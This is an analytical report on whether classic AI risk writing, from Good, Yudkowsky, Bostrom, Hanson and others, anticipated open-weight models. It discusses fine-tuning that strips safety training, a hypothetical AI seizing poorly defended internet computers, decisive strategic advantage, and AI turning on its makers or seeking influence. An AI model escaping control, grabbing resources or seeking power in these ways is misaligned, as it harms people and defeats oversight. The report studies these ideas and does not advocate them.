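# Did classic AI risk writing anticipate open-weight models?

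## What open weights are, and what counts as having anticipated them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Companies have released many such models since 2023, and the best trail the best closed models by months. By 2023, people had been writing about catastrophic risk from advanced AI for well over a decade. Some expected a single project to control the most important AI, some warned that dangerous AI would spread to anyone who wanted it, and some did both. Whether any of them anticipated open weights depends on exactly what the companies released and how much a writer must have said to count as having anticipated it.

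### Training, running and fine-tuning a model

Current general-purpose models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so anyone who wants them has to do the training or obtain a copy.

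The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation. The weights stay fixed while the computer passes a user's input through them. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets a trained model for free and pays only to run it.

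Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. They therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Some of the older warnings depend on this difference between a model anyone can download and one anyone can run at home.

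Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data to adapt it to a task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a small team might adapt one to a minority language that no large company serves. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

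### Using a company's servers, downloading, and the word "open"

A company can sell the use of a model without handing over its weights. It may offer an app, as the image generator Midjourney does, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API; Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. In each case the weights stay on the servers, so the company can still turn a customer away, watch for abuse or withdraw the model.

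Tse and colleagues note that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Sites that host the files can remove them, which will stop a casual user, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. Unlike the decision to keep a model closed, the decision to publish its weights can't be reversed.

People often call these models "open source", but the term is wrong for most of them. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, study, modify and share it. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, applies those four freedoms to AI. To meet version 1.0, InfoQ (2024) reported, developers must release the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and detailed information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative also wants them to share the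 data itself where the law allows. Few well-known models qualify. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among those that do not. Meta publishes code for running Llama but not for training it, and attaches a restrictive licence.

The distinction matters for reading older texts because their authors mostly worried about the publication of research or source code. Someone who has a model's training code but not its weights must still pay to train it, whereas someone who has the weights can run and change the model, even without the code or data needed to reproduce it from scratch. That is why Özcan and colleagues treat access to the weights as the more pressing question for governance. Licences do little to limit what people can do with the weights. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models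 anyway.

### Which texts count as classic

In this report, classic AI risk writing means work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI published before 2023. Three people dominate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who is best known in this field for his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and also wrote a paper on openness in AI development. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was for years their most persistent critic. The literature also includes the people who responded to them.

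*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts in which the two argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Most of the book's claims date from the autumn and winter of 2008, so this report uses the date of the original post when judging whether a claim anticipated open weights.

This report counts only writing published before 2023, when companies began to release capable weights in earnest. A writer who said in 2024 that such weights would be public was describing something that had already happened. Someone's later recollection of having expected it also can't substitute for what they published at the time.

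Texts written before the cutoff required different amounts of foresight. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. After that, observers could see that a leading laboratory might publish its weights, so writing about the practice in 2021 took less imagination than writing about it in 2008. In 2008, the closest question under debate was whether AI programs could share anything they had learned with one another.

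### Forecast, warning, possibility, assumption

A writer can treat a future event in at least four ways, and readers looking back tend to run them together.

A forecast is the plainest. The writer states that companies will publish the weights of powerful models, perhaps with a date or a probability.

A conditional warning has the form "if this is published, then that will follow", and its author takes no position on whether anyone will publish. Suppose a locksmith warns in 1990 that burglaries will double if the maker of the town's most common lock publishes its key patterns. The maker publishes them in 1995. This alone doesn't show that the locksmith was right, because he predicted only what would happen to burglaries after publication. If burglaries rise from 100 in 1994 to 104 in 1996, the warning looks wrong, or at least early. If they rise to 200, it looks much better, unless burglaries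 also doubled in neighbouring towns that use other locks. If the maker had kept the patterns secret, perhaps because of the warning, nobody would have learned whether the locksmith was right.

Companies that post weights have met the condition in many old warnings of the form "if this happens, harm will follow." Showing that harm followed requires separate evidence, both that it occurred and that it came through the posted weights.

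A writer who allows for a possibility commits to less than one who predicts it. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he tried not to ask what would happen and preferred to ask, "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" Few things about the future seemed forced to him, so he visualised several outcomes and focused on what his theory ruled out.

Six days earlier, he had publicly sorted outcomes this way in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He allowed for three routes to advanced AI. In one, programmers push a system up to average human ability fairly smoothly, although the system has no insight into its own workings. He thought this unlikely and conceded that it would count as "a hit against me to some degree". He ruled out other outcomes altogether, including the one he took Hanson to expect, in which a large population of specialised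 AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve together. He warned that he might be misreading Hanson.

This method is useful for judging predictions because a permitted outcome earns the writer little credit or blame, while a prohibited one counts heavily against the theory. But a writer who permits every outcome can never be surprised and has anticipated nothing. A commenter under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* made a related complaint, that Yudkowsky kept offering arguments that foom was possible as though they proved it inevitable. Readers today can make the same mistake on an author's behalf by reading an old sentence that says AI might spread as a prediction that it would.

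Finally, a writer can assume for the sake of argument that an event won't happen. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools in a closed loop until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He stipulated that UberTool would keep its main improvements to itself, and used that premise to ask what would convince an investor that such a plan could work. His own view was the opposite. Four days later he listed information leaks among the factors that keep competitors close, because rivals copy the best.

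Assumptions of this kind still matter. An argument about AI may depend on the leading project keeping its crucial material private. If the leading projects' close followers release theirs, that argument may no longer apply to the world, even though its author predicted nothing false. How much this weakens the argument depends on how much of it relies on that assumption.

### Three tests

The first and easiest test to apply is whether the writer made the claim before the event and before any obvious precedent, such as GPT-2.

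Predictions also differ in what they expected to spread and how. Ideas, code and weights can all spread, and each gives the recipient something different. This can happen because researchers publish their work, hardware gets cheaper, spies steal, or companies release things deliberately. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its ability without seeing its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this effectively with as few as 1,000 examples. They also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A writer who warned that thieves would take a leading model's weights therefore correctly identified what would spread, but not how weights have become public.

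Vague claims should get little credit for anticipating open weights. "AI capability will spread one way or another" is probably true, but it would have been true under almost any history of the technology. It is much like what Yudkowsky called an "antiprediction", a statement that sounds bold but covers nearly the whole range of outcomes. His example was telling a man with a lottery ticket that he won't win.

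The last test is whether the opposite outcome would have counted against the claim. Yudkowsky applied a version of this test to himself when he asked how worried he felt that he would one day have to write an excuse. A writer whose theory fits both a world full of open weights and a world without any would never need to write one, but also gets no credit for anticipating open weights.

One claim from the debate shows how the tests apply. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that someone who writes a new AI program can sometimes get raw data from elsewhere but "will not buy any preprocessed cognitive content". He meant that each system would have to do its own learning, because programs with different designs store what they learn in effectively different languages. The claim is early enough, and it concerns learned content, which is much closer to weights than ideas or code are. It is also exposed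 to later evidence, because although he described it as the rule in the field of his day, he put the burden of proof on anyone who expected the rule to change. Developers now routinely start from weights that another company trained, which counts against the claim.

But he had allowed an exception for systems with the same design and the same programmers, which might, with a fair amount of work, pass learned content between them. Whoever downloads an open-weight model gets the design together with the weights, so nothing has to be translated from one design to another. His reason therefore holds up better than his conclusion. Content may well be hard to move between unlike systems, but developers found that they could copy the whole system instead.

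Even a claim that passes every test is weaker evidence than one would like. Hanson argued in the same debate that a method of prediction should be checked on nearby cases, where many similar forecasts come due within a short time. Open weights are a single development, and the old texts contain only a handful of statements relevant to it. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the same facts usually fit more than one theory. His example was the steady growth in computing power, which can be explained as a trend over time, as the return on rising investment, or as the product of researchers who think at a certain speed. These explanations lead to different predictions once conditions change. The spread of open weights likewise fits both the theory that knowledge always leaks and the theory that a few companies had commercial reasons to give their models away, in which case the releases could stop.

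## The expectation of one leading project, and the case against it

Several classic writers expected that one project, or very few, would hold the AI that mattered by the time it became dangerous. This single-project picture rests on four premises: a few insights decide how fast AI progresses, one project has them first, its AI then improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and the project (or the AI itself) uses the lead to stop them.

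No single text sets out the argument in quite this form. In the 1960s, Good described AI that designs better AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this process would be quick and would happen inside one system, and Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* how long a lead a project would need. The argument matters for open weights because if other projects can't catch the leader, it makes little difference whether they sell their models, keep them private or post them online.

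### Why the first machine might run away from the rest

The mathematician Irving John Good supplied the starting point. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Whether one machine would also get far ahead of other machines depends on how long the explosion takes and how far behind the next project is, and Good's definition doesn't specify either.

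In a post of 2 December 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky imagined a moderately capable AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great deal of computing power. Ten thousand times as much computing might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but every later improvement to its code would also run on all that hardware, and so would be worth more. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go from subcritical to supercritical when someone adds more of the same material. He added that the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

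Yudkowsky expected a further jump from insight. Once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, to the point of rewriting a standard textbook on the subject, it could improve the process that was improving it. A smooth climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right size at every stage, and he thought people who assumed such returns were making up a convenient story. He conceded that bottlenecks and lucky breaks made the curve impossible to calculate, so he kept to a qualitative prediction, "AI go FOOM". Elsewhere in the debate he called a fast, local jump likely, with "fast" meaning roughly weeks or hours rather than years or decades. This forecast commits him to more than his list of permitted outcomes does.

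Bostrom put the idea into a formula. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into a system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The system's intelligence, I, then grows at the rate

dI/dt = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

The effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. He thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level. Programmers might lack one key insight for years while everything else was ready, and the final breakthrough could then take the AI from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. This is the clearest version of the premise that a few insights determine progress, and Bostrom offered it as one possibility among several.

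One of his illustrations shows why even a small lead could matter. Suppose a system has been doubling in capability every 18 months under constant effort from outside, c. In Bostrom's formula this means that recalcitrance falls as capability rises. At the crossover the system's own effort equals c, so the total has doubled, and from then on

dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system reaches a thousand times its crossover capability within 17.9 months, and the equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, although Bostrom notes that physical limits would interfere before then.

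Solving the equation for the months in between gives a gain of less than fourfold after a year and about 25-fold after 17 months. A rival on the same curve but two months behind would have about 70 per cent of the leader's capability at the one-year mark. When the leader reached its thousandfold gain, the rival's gain would be only twelvefold. The race would look close until the leader pulled away within weeks, near the end. Bostrom meant the model only as an illustration, and the result depends entirely on recalcitrance continuing to fall.

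### How long a lead lasts

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days, though his next chapter includes weeks). Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one but did not rule it out. One reason was that the first human-level system might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply.

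For the expectation of one leading project, the length of the takeoff matters only relative to the gap between the leader and the next project. To get a sense of that gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
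| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb end with the Soviet Union's 1955 test of a two-stage device, because its 1953 bomb had a different and weaker design.

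Bostrom concluded that the leading project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Two projects would therefore be very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, several probably would in a slow one, and a moderate takeoff could go either way. His examples weaken the case for a single project in a moderate takeoff, because in half of them the follower was four months behind or less, so even a one-year takeoff would have included two projects.

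Bostrom argued that the leading project could still pull away when two takeoffs overlapped. In his example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared the projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front starts down the other side.

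The six cases are a narrow basis for a claim about AI. All of them are military or space programmes run by two governments that hid as much as they could, yet the followers often benefited from espionage and public information. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be closer to AI because they need no new physical infrastructure. Mathematicians usually publish their inventions, but he gave public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, as an exception. Academics found two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret. Large software projects might be an even better comparison, but he found typical lags hard to state because developers release software in instalments and rival products do different things.

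Bostrom also measures only the gap between the first holder of a technology and the second. That suits the question of whether the leader can win, but the later entries in his table are more informative about how a technology spreads. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. North Korea, the most recent holder listed, tested one in 2006, more than sixty years after the first holder. Each country had to build its own bomb, but when a company posts a model's weights, the third holder and the thousandth can download them on the same afternoon.

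Bostrom wrote that a leader faces a headwind when followers can easily copy its ideas, especially where the law protects intellectual property weakly. He thought this headwind might weaken once the leader was far enough ahead, because followers might no longer understand what it was doing or might have technology too primitive to use its innovations. An AI in the lead would also be better at keeping secrets, because its parts, unlike a company's employees, would have no separate interests that could lead them to sell what they knew. His analysis covers rivals who take something from the leader, but not a close competitor who gives its own system to everyone.

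### From a lead to control

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A project that used such a lead to suppress its competitors could form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI, or a set of strong, self-enforcing global norms.

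A project that gains a decisive advantage may not use it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thought it may have been able to achieve decisive military superiority. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or launching a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it, and nobody formed a singleton. Bostrom listed reasons why human organisations hold back, such as risk aversion and moral limits, and argued that an AI might have none of them.

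KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion in *Superintelligence 7* of how much of a lead would be enough. One participant offered as an example the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Participants also disputed whether the United States could have beaten the Soviet Union with a handful of atom bombs, since the Soviets had survived the loss of much of their army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

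One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about ten thousand times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later became the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it take over. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The claim that a leader can stop its rivals therefore depends heavily on fast takeoff, so the two shouldn't count as independent reasons for expecting one leading project.

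Bostrom was much less certain about who would lead. He expected governments to try to nationalise a project they thought close to takeoff, but he couldn't rule out that intelligence agencies would miss one. He thought success might take a very large research programme or only a small team, and he didn't exclude a lone hacker. He wrote that a small project would have a better chance if most earlier progress had appeared in the open literature or as open-source software.

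In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom comes closest to anticipating open weights when he recognises that public material would help small projects compete for the lead. He makes the point only conditionally, though, and the material is an ingredient for a system that someone still has to build. He also assumed that AI research requires only a personal computer, which made monitoring seem difficult and a win by a small project conceivable. Training a leading system is now far beyond a small group's means, so a small group working with a model close to the frontier has usually downloaded it.

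### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson began by attacking the premise about insights, using the example of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that computers could help people build tools that would help them build better tools, which is close to the self-improving loop that worried Yudkowsky. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

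Engelbart understood the key ideas years before almost anyone else, but Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped him much. Hanson argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If AI is like this, no project can get far ahead by having the right idea first.

In a post of 16 November 2008, included in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he then listed general factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows when a few design choices determine quality, when past wins make further wins easier, or when competitors start with very unequal resources. It shrinks when firms need inputs from one another, when they own shares in each other, and when information leaks. Shared standards make leaks more valuable, because competitors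 that build things the same way can understand and use what they learn.

Hanson saw some reason for optimism in history. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, the most uneven outcome possible, but farming and industry produced far smaller gaps between those who had them first and those who followed. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he expected this to hold for the next big innovation too. The trend is suggestive at best, since it rests on only two or three cases.

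Hanson's most direct answer to Yudkowsky was his 6 December post, "Shared AI Wins". Yudkowsky had argued that AI systems with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start out in a confusing variety and then settle on a common form, as happened when steam-powered cars disappeared. He said researchers at AI conferences showed off incompatible designs because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards and share sources. As standards settled, he argued, competitors would concentrate on small variations of the accepted approach, and anyone who stuck with an odd one would fall behind.

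This came from Hanson's view that an AI would need an enormous amount of content as well as a good structure, and that nobody could assemble the content alone. He admired Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, because its developers took sharing seriously. He said Cyc's content might or might not get a community of sharing AI developers started. If brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains) arrived first, their content might serve instead. He expected groups that shared enough standards to build on each other's improvements to usually beat loners who started from scratch.

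The prediction about standards has held up well, since developers did converge on similar neural networks and do build on each other's trained models. The view of intelligence has held up less well. In the same post, Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and current models learn from examples in much that way. He was closer when he told Yudkowsky in the comments that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content. Text written by people is a large part of these models' training data, although no community of database writers had to prepare it first.

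Hanson also denied that a lead would have to end in domination. On 5 December he separated two dangers that people often discussed together. One is that the winners of a race to build AI treat the losers badly, and the other is that the AI turns on its makers. He proposed ordinary economic remedies for the first, taking an example from *Imperial*, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend money to the great powers. A player whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country threatening it. AI projects could likewise merge, share information or buy shares in each other, and leaks and common standards would narrow the gaps even if nobody cooperated on purpose. He expected that a race would usually produce moderate inequality.

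In Hanson's account, competitors trade, leak, copy, invest in each other and agree on standards, but each still has a product to sell. He gave good reasons why knowledge about AI would spread among companies already in the business. The closest he came to describing a public stock of trained content was the "sharing AI community" around Cyc. A company that trains a model at great expense and then lets anyone download it for free, including its customers and competitors, goes well beyond the sharing he described.

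### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list but disagreed about which would matter most. He added several others, including that competitors would vary more in quality if their designs were very different or if their output made them better at producing more. Engelbart's tools had helped his team, but not enough for it to build much better ones, so Yudkowsky compared them to bonds with a low interest rate. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own code would gain far more from each improvement and could use all of that gain to improve itself further.

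In his comments on the list, he also wrote that competitors share information more readily when they have similar values and expect rewards to rise gradually with success, and less readily when each wants to be first to the Holy Grail. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI projects with different values would be less inclined to cooperate. This is a general tendency that doesn't rule out exceptions, but it suggests that AI companies would be unlikely to publish their best work. He noted in the same exchange that several actors can in principle use one good design unless patents prevent it. Computing power is different, because an AI that seizes the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against other AIs.

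Yudkowsky's post of 3 December, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", has the fullest argument that progress would stay inside one system. It claims that nobody buys preprocessed cognitive content for a new AI program. Yudkowsky extended this to improvements in source code, since an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. Abstract insights are easier to share, but he observed that only a few algorithms in the field had come into general use. Cheap computing power would also make sharing less attractive, because a developer could take the raw data and let the new system do its own learning.

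He also doubted that an economy of specialised AIs could exist at all. He argued that a single human ability, such as doing research in biology, draws on many parts of the mind working together. An AI with only that ability would be like a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Anything able to replace a human researcher could therefore learn many other jobs, and would have little reason to depend on trade with specialists. Yudkowsky was more accurate about this than about the exchange of content. The models that companies have released since 2023 are mostly general, and users adapt them to special tasks.

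Later in the post, Yudkowsky supposed that he was wrong about sharing, and imagined a community of different AIs that trade knowledge, code and insights, so that each gets most of its improvements from outside. "The humans are not out of the woods," he wrote. The AIs could pass improvements to each other, but nobody could install them in a human brain. The brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even people copied into computers would be hard to improve, because their minds would keep the brain's tangled, undocumented structure. In a world economy of minds, people would be like a country that can't attract investment or adopt new technology.

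Economists' standard reply to such worries is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so fast AIs should still find it worthwhile to employ slow humans. Yudkowsky answered that this principle also implies there should be no unemployment, which exists because hiring people has costs, such as training them, checking their work and finding out whether to trust them. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would need to spend what felt like a year explaining a problem, and would get back a slow and probably wrong answer. Unless someone had built the AIs to care about people for their own sake, the AIs would have no reason to keep people around.

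The passage suggests that if Hanson had proved that AI progress would be shared widely, Yudkowsky would have changed his mind about the shape of the takeoff but not about its danger. Open weights likewise count against his claim that learned content stays within the project that produced it. They do not by themselves undermine his claim that AI with the wrong goals would be fatal, because he made that claim for worlds with many AIs as well as for worlds with one. His critics can fairly complain that this makes the conclusion hard to test by looking at who has which model. The argument needs separate support for its premises about speed and goals.

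Two days later, in a discussion with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that of the two dangers Hanson had separated, he worried mainly about AI turning on its makers. To prevent this, he thought, someone would have to build an AI that could modify itself a billion times without changing its final goals, and those goals would have to be exactly right at the start. He regarded this as an unsolved mathematical problem that sharing profits among the projects would not help solve. Hanson asked why developers couldn't slow down as their systems approached human level, test them, and learn something about how they would behave later. Yudkowsky had already said that testing was no solution, because a system's circumstances after takeoff would differ too much from those of the tests.

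Both men therefore had reasons to pay little attention to who might hold a copy. Hanson thought wide distribution was normal and mostly helpful, while Yudkowsky thought a single uncontrolled AI would be enough to cause disaster, whoever built it. The worry that sharing dangerous AI would make things worse by putting it in more hands comes from a different part of the literature.

### Pictures with many systems

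Bostrom did not treat a single winner as certain. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* is about multipolar outcomes, in which several independent actors hold comparably advanced AI after the takeoff. He thought such an outcome might arise without anyone planning it and might later become a singleton.

Most of the chapter explores an economic model that Bostrom associated with Hanson, in which cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly in a society with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages fall towards the cost of running a machine to do the same work. Bostrom compared human workers to American horses, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People who owned capital could still become very rich, since nearly all income would go to the owners of machines, whereas roughly 30 per cent has gone to capital in the past.

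In this world, an employer can create a digital worker as easily as loading a program, and delete it when demand falls. Investors put great effort into training one excellent worker, then use it as a template for millions of copies a day. This resembles an open-weight model in one respect, because training is expensive and each further copy costs almost nothing. But the copies in Bostrom's scenario are property, and he assumes that the law prevents unauthorized copying, so the owner of a good template profits from every copy. If the owner posted the template online, competitors could run it for the price of the hardware.

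Later writers expected many AI systems to exist earlier, before and during takeoff. Christiano argued in "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that AI too weak to transform the world overnight would already be useful enough to speed up the economy. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, no single project would suddenly emerge far ahead of the rest, because competitors and governments would have been using slightly worse AI for years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander infers from this view that ordinary political and economic competition would decide most of the outcome, though a few big actors, such as the US and Chinese governments or the largest corporations, might still have special influence.

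Slow takeoff does not guarantee that power stays divided. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) replied to people who thought gradual progress had ruled out the single-project picture. He argued from historical cases and called his argument at best one among many. In the discussion KatjaGrace had started, he also defended the example of the Spanish conquests. The Spaniards had help from local rebels, but in his view the comparison still held because an AI could get similar help. It might advise one side in a war between human powers and be in charge when the war ended. If so, we can infer little about how many projects will remain at the end of a takeoff from how many there were at the start.

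Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) described a catastrophe with no single culprit. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to machine-learning systems that pursue easily measured goals, until people can no longer correct course. Some of the systems may also have learned to seek influence for its own sake. The scenario depends on AI being used throughout the economy, but it would unfold in much the same way if three companies ran all of that AI on their own servers and rented out access.

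In the same year Eric Drexler, better known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that advanced AI would look less like a single agent with goals and more like a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task. AI would also do much of the work of developing new services. This undermines the assumption that a superintelligence must be one thing in one place. But the proposal leaves open who would own the services, and if anything, providing AI as a service suggests a company that keeps the weights to itself.

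Andrew Critch's essay on multipolar failure (2021) describes a scenario in which companies automate one department after another, including management. They end up trading mainly with each other in a self-sustaining web of production that gradually ups the resources people need to live. No company has to be far ahead, and any that slows down loses out to its competitors. OpenAI had already published the weights of GPT-2 by then, so Critch would have needed the least foresight of the three to write about downloadable models. But competitive pressure between firms drives his scenario, and that pressure would exist whether they shared a public model or each kept a private one.

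All three correctly expected many systems and many users, and on that point they described the years after 2023 better than the single-project picture did. But their arguments concern many owners. In each, a company could still withdraw a system from its customers, and none of the arguments depends on the developer having given up that power.

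## Early warnings that dangerous AI would spread

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone to develop the single-project picture, but both also expected that the power to cause a catastrophe would spread. So did several writers who took no position on which project would lead. Between 2000 and 2022, these writers gave different accounts of what would spread, how it would spread, and who they feared would get it.

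### Careless builders and malicious users

AI could cause harm because a careless builder gives a powerful AI the wrong goals and loses control of it, perhaps while trying to cure cancer, or because a malicious user hurts people with an AI that works as intended. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that people kept asking him what would happen if the wrong people got hold of AI, and missed the danger of an AI that nobody controls. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added that an AI needn't be malicious to be dangerous, because it may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive.

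The number of careless builders grows when more groups can build powerful AI. A malicious user needs only a working system, whoever built it, so posting a model's weights helps malicious users directly. The effect on careless building is less obvious, because an AI able to escape human control might do so in its developer's lab before anyone posted its weights. Posting the weights would add to that danger mainly if the model was still safe but gave other groups a head start on building a more powerful one.

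### Knowledge and cheap computing

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication, and that he thought these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. Joy expected that, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare materials or large facilities, which would put them within reach of individuals and small groups. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He worried about both accidents and deliberate abuse.

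Joy's claim about access is a forecast. His claim about catastrophe is closer to a conditional warning, because he hoped people would give up the most dangerous lines of research. Neither claim describes open weights well. Training a leading AI model takes large facilities, and someone who downloads the weights can do without those facilities only because a company has already done the training. That person also needs much less knowledge than Joy supposed, since running a model doesn't require knowing how to build one.

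In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote about cheap computing and proposed a "Moore's law of mad science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's version would lower a threshold of 160 to 150 in fifteen years, which on the usual IQ scale would raise the number of people above it about thirteenfold.

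The joke had a serious argument behind it. More computing power lets people get results by brute force and by combining techniques they don't understand, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it would also help them give an AI the right goals. He could accept a world in which people failed to build AI, but not one in which they built it and failed to make it safe, and cheaper hardware made that outcome easier to reach. He worried about careless builders, who would need less and less skill.

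The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that Moore's law alone would not solve it. This is compatible with the view that more computing power makes AI easier to build, if computing power can partly replace insight, but the two views suggest different things about who gets AI. A small group can keep an insight to itself, whereas anyone with money can buy a computer. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told Horgan that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

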